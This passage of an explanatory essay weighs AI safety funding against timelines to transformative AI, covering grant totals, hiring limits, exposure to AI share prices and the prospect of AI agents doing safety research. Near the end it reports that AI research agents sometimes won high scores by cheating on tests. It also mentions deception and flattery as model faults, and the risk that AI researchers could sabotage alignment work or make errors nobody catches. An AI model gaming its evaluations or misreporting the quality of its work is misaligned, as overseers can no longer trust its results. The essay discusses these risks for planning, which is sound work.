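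Money is growing faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), with figures that add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

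The second total is uncertain because many entries are best guesses, some money appears twice when one funder gives to another, and $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Some of the largest grants also cover several years. The research group Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. Even so, funding per person has probably risen a lot. It was about $500,000 in 2025, and this year's commitments would bring it to more than $1.1 million for a field of 1,600 people.

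These figures roughly show where the field sits in the table. Between now and the end of 2027, 1,600 people can do about 1,700 researcher-years of work. With the example's weights, putting all effort into early arrival would be right only if that work reduced the marginal return on early projects by less than a quarter. This would mean the field has barely begun to use up its best ideas.

Coefficient Giving is also too large to act like the newcomer with 10 units. It accounts for about 54% of the money on Manifund's list for 2026. If the other funders divided their money equally between the two scenarios, Coefficient Giving would have to put about 63% of its own into early arrival and 37% into late to reach the best total split. Last year it launched a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across arrival dates. This kind of arrangement fits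 the model, though Coefficient Giving gives no figures for how much money each approach gets.

### How much early arrival can absorb

Forethought argues that if AI arrives soon, the field will run short of people before it runs short of money. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well because there would be too little time to start large projects or train researchers. With more time, funders could build organisations up gradually.

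Whether hiring a new researcher helps depends on how much time is left. Suppose they need a year of training, which takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. Someone who starts in December 2026 does one month of useful work by the end of 2027 but takes 2.4 months of the colleague's time, so hiring them makes things worse if AI arrives then. If it arrives at the end of 2028, they do 13 months of useful work for the same 2.4 months. So a limit on early work could be quite strict for beginners while leaving plenty of room for people who already have the skills.

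Coefficient Giving, a funder, reports the same shortage. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is its main constraint. It has responded by simplifying its process, so that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. A $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety went through 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions raise the amount the field can absorb, but they may also let through weaker projects, which would lower the return on later money. The funder says it still rejects good proposals, so it has not yet run out of things to fund.

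Small projects may be short of money even now. Manifund describes a $1 million round this year in which reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the money covered only 33 projects, at about $30,000 each. Coefficient Giving's view and the results of this round may both be accurate for different parts of the field, since a large funder's staff cannot examine hundreds of tiny grants.

The limit on how much money the field can absorb can also rise. Kairos, an organisation that recruits people into AI safety, has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It has doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more today than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. On this view, a funder who expects far more money later should spend quickly now to raise the limit, even if that spending at first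 mostly helps prepare for later arrival dates.

AI safety may receive far more money. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and donors may prefer global health or animal welfare. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that fortunes from AI could add about $37 billion a year in giving across all causes, TNW reports.

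Suppose, generously, that a quarter of that went to AI safety. With the present $1.85 billion, the total would be about $11 billion a year. If work on early arrival could use only $3 billion a year, it would get 27% of the total, compared with the 57% it would otherwise get under logarithmic returns. The rest would go to work on late arrival or into savings, since work on late arrival can partly wait.

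### Funding that depends on AI companies

Savings meant for a late arrival of transformative AI may lose their value if they are held in AI shares. AI could arrive late because progress stalls, and a stall would probably cut the share prices behind much of the field's funding. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely it is that the leading companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on his draft shared a 10% estimate from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another thought such a loss might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had slowed down.

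That would be true if the slowdown were permanent, but if transformative AI is only delayed, the field will still need the money. In the worked example with logarithmic returns, suppose that if AI arrives late, there is an even chance that other people will add 100 researcher-years and an even chance that a crash will cut this to 20. The average is 60, and a planner who was certain of 60 would put 91% of today's budget into work on early arrival and 9% into work on late arrival. Allowing for the crash raises the best share for late arrival to 20%, for the same reason that the chance of an AI winter favours some work on late arrival now.

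A funder can get some of the same protection by selling AI shares now and holding other assets. This works less well if a slump in AI drags down the whole economy, which one of Chen's commenters says some Anthropic employees expect.

### Safety research by AI systems

Forethought thinks AI labour might be a much easier way to spend large sums than hiring people. Once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as the money allows, without having to find them. In October, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discussed in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) why donors might pay for AI labour during the period of fastest progress. If such labour worked well, returns to money would diminish more slowly, at least until the copies ran out of good problems to work on.

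There is some evidence that automated safety research already works on problems with a clear score. Anthropic tested nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for humans supervising AI more capable than themselves. Methods are scored by how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability they recover. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. Over five more days, the AI researchers recovered 97%. They used 800 hours of agent time, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

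For comparison, $500,000 a year per person is about $250 per working hour. At $22 an hour, $100 million would buy 4.5 million hours of agent time, or about 2,300 working years, more than everyone at safety organisations together worked in 2025. An hour of agent time is not the same as an hour of an experienced person's time, so this comparison only shows how cheap the labour is.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study by members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares AI agents with human researchers more directly. The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattering the user, without making the models less capable. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to design a method for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The agents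 did no better when they started from the humans' ideas. Their methods also worked on a test they had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the humans had only one attempt each, whereas cheap labour is valuable because it can try many times, so the result is weak evidence of what the same people could do in a month.

Cheap AI labour removes some kinds of crowding, but a field can still use up its problems. On Anthropic's task only 3% of the gap remained, so another 800 hours could add almost nothing, and the agents would need a new problem with its own score. Anthropic says designing those scores is now the main bottleneck, and it found that its agents sometimes got high scores by cheating in ways it had not foreseen. Suppose people spend 40% of a project designing the test and 60% finding and trying methods. If AI did all of the second part, the same people could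 finish 2.5 times as many projects. After that, more AI labour would add nothing until the field had more people who could design tests.

The effect of AI labour on the best split depends on whether it adds a fixed amount of work or multiplies what each dollar achieves. As discussed earlier, if AI systems add a fixed amount of work in both scenarios, that is a reason to move today's budget towards early arrival. Suppose instead that money aimed at late arrival achieves four times as much, because funders will have years to use AI workers. With logarithmic returns, the best split doesn't change, because log(4 × effort) is log(effort) plus a constant, which doesn't affect the marginal return. With square-root returns, late arrival's weight doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, and its share rises from 36% to 69%.

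Time may be scarcer than labour if useful AI researchers appear only shortly before the deadline. Forethought expects that after an early arrival, people will have little time to use AI labour they can control before far more capable systems appear. Running more copies of the AI researchers doesn't fully make up for the lack of time, because some experiments can't start until others finish. If each round takes two weeks, six months allows 13 rounds and three years allows 78, however many copies work in parallel.

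The work also needs computing power. Anthropic's experiment used small models, the larger with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). If half of the $18,000 went on training and that half rose in proportion to model size, the work would cost about $900,000 on a model 100 times larger, or more than $1,100 an hour. On that guess, AI researchers would cost over four times as much per hour as people did in 2025. The gains on small models also did not hold up when Anthropic tried the methods in production, as The Decoder pointed out. Funders are responding to the need for computing power. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and in October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to safety and security research on AI agents in Britain.

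AI labour may also produce work that looks right but is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI researchers that aren't sabotaging the work could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, because much alignment research involves loosely defined tasks that are hard to check. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. More copies of the same model wouldn't help much, since they would tend to make the same mistake. Such work could count as a large amount of effort on the returns curve while adding nothing, or do harm by encouraging a company to go ahead. This danger is greatest for problems without a clear score, which the experiments so far leave out.

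AI could be less useful for safety research than for building more powerful AI. thezvi's *AI #194* reported in November that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperforms on safety research tasks. Suppose AI makes capability research twice as fast and safety research only 1.3 times as fast. A deadline that was two years away is then one year away, and the field completes 35% less safety work before it. Under logarithmic returns, this loss wouldn't change the best split if it reduced the work done for both scenarios by the same proportion. But faster progress would also make early arrival more likely, which would shift the best split towards the early scenario.
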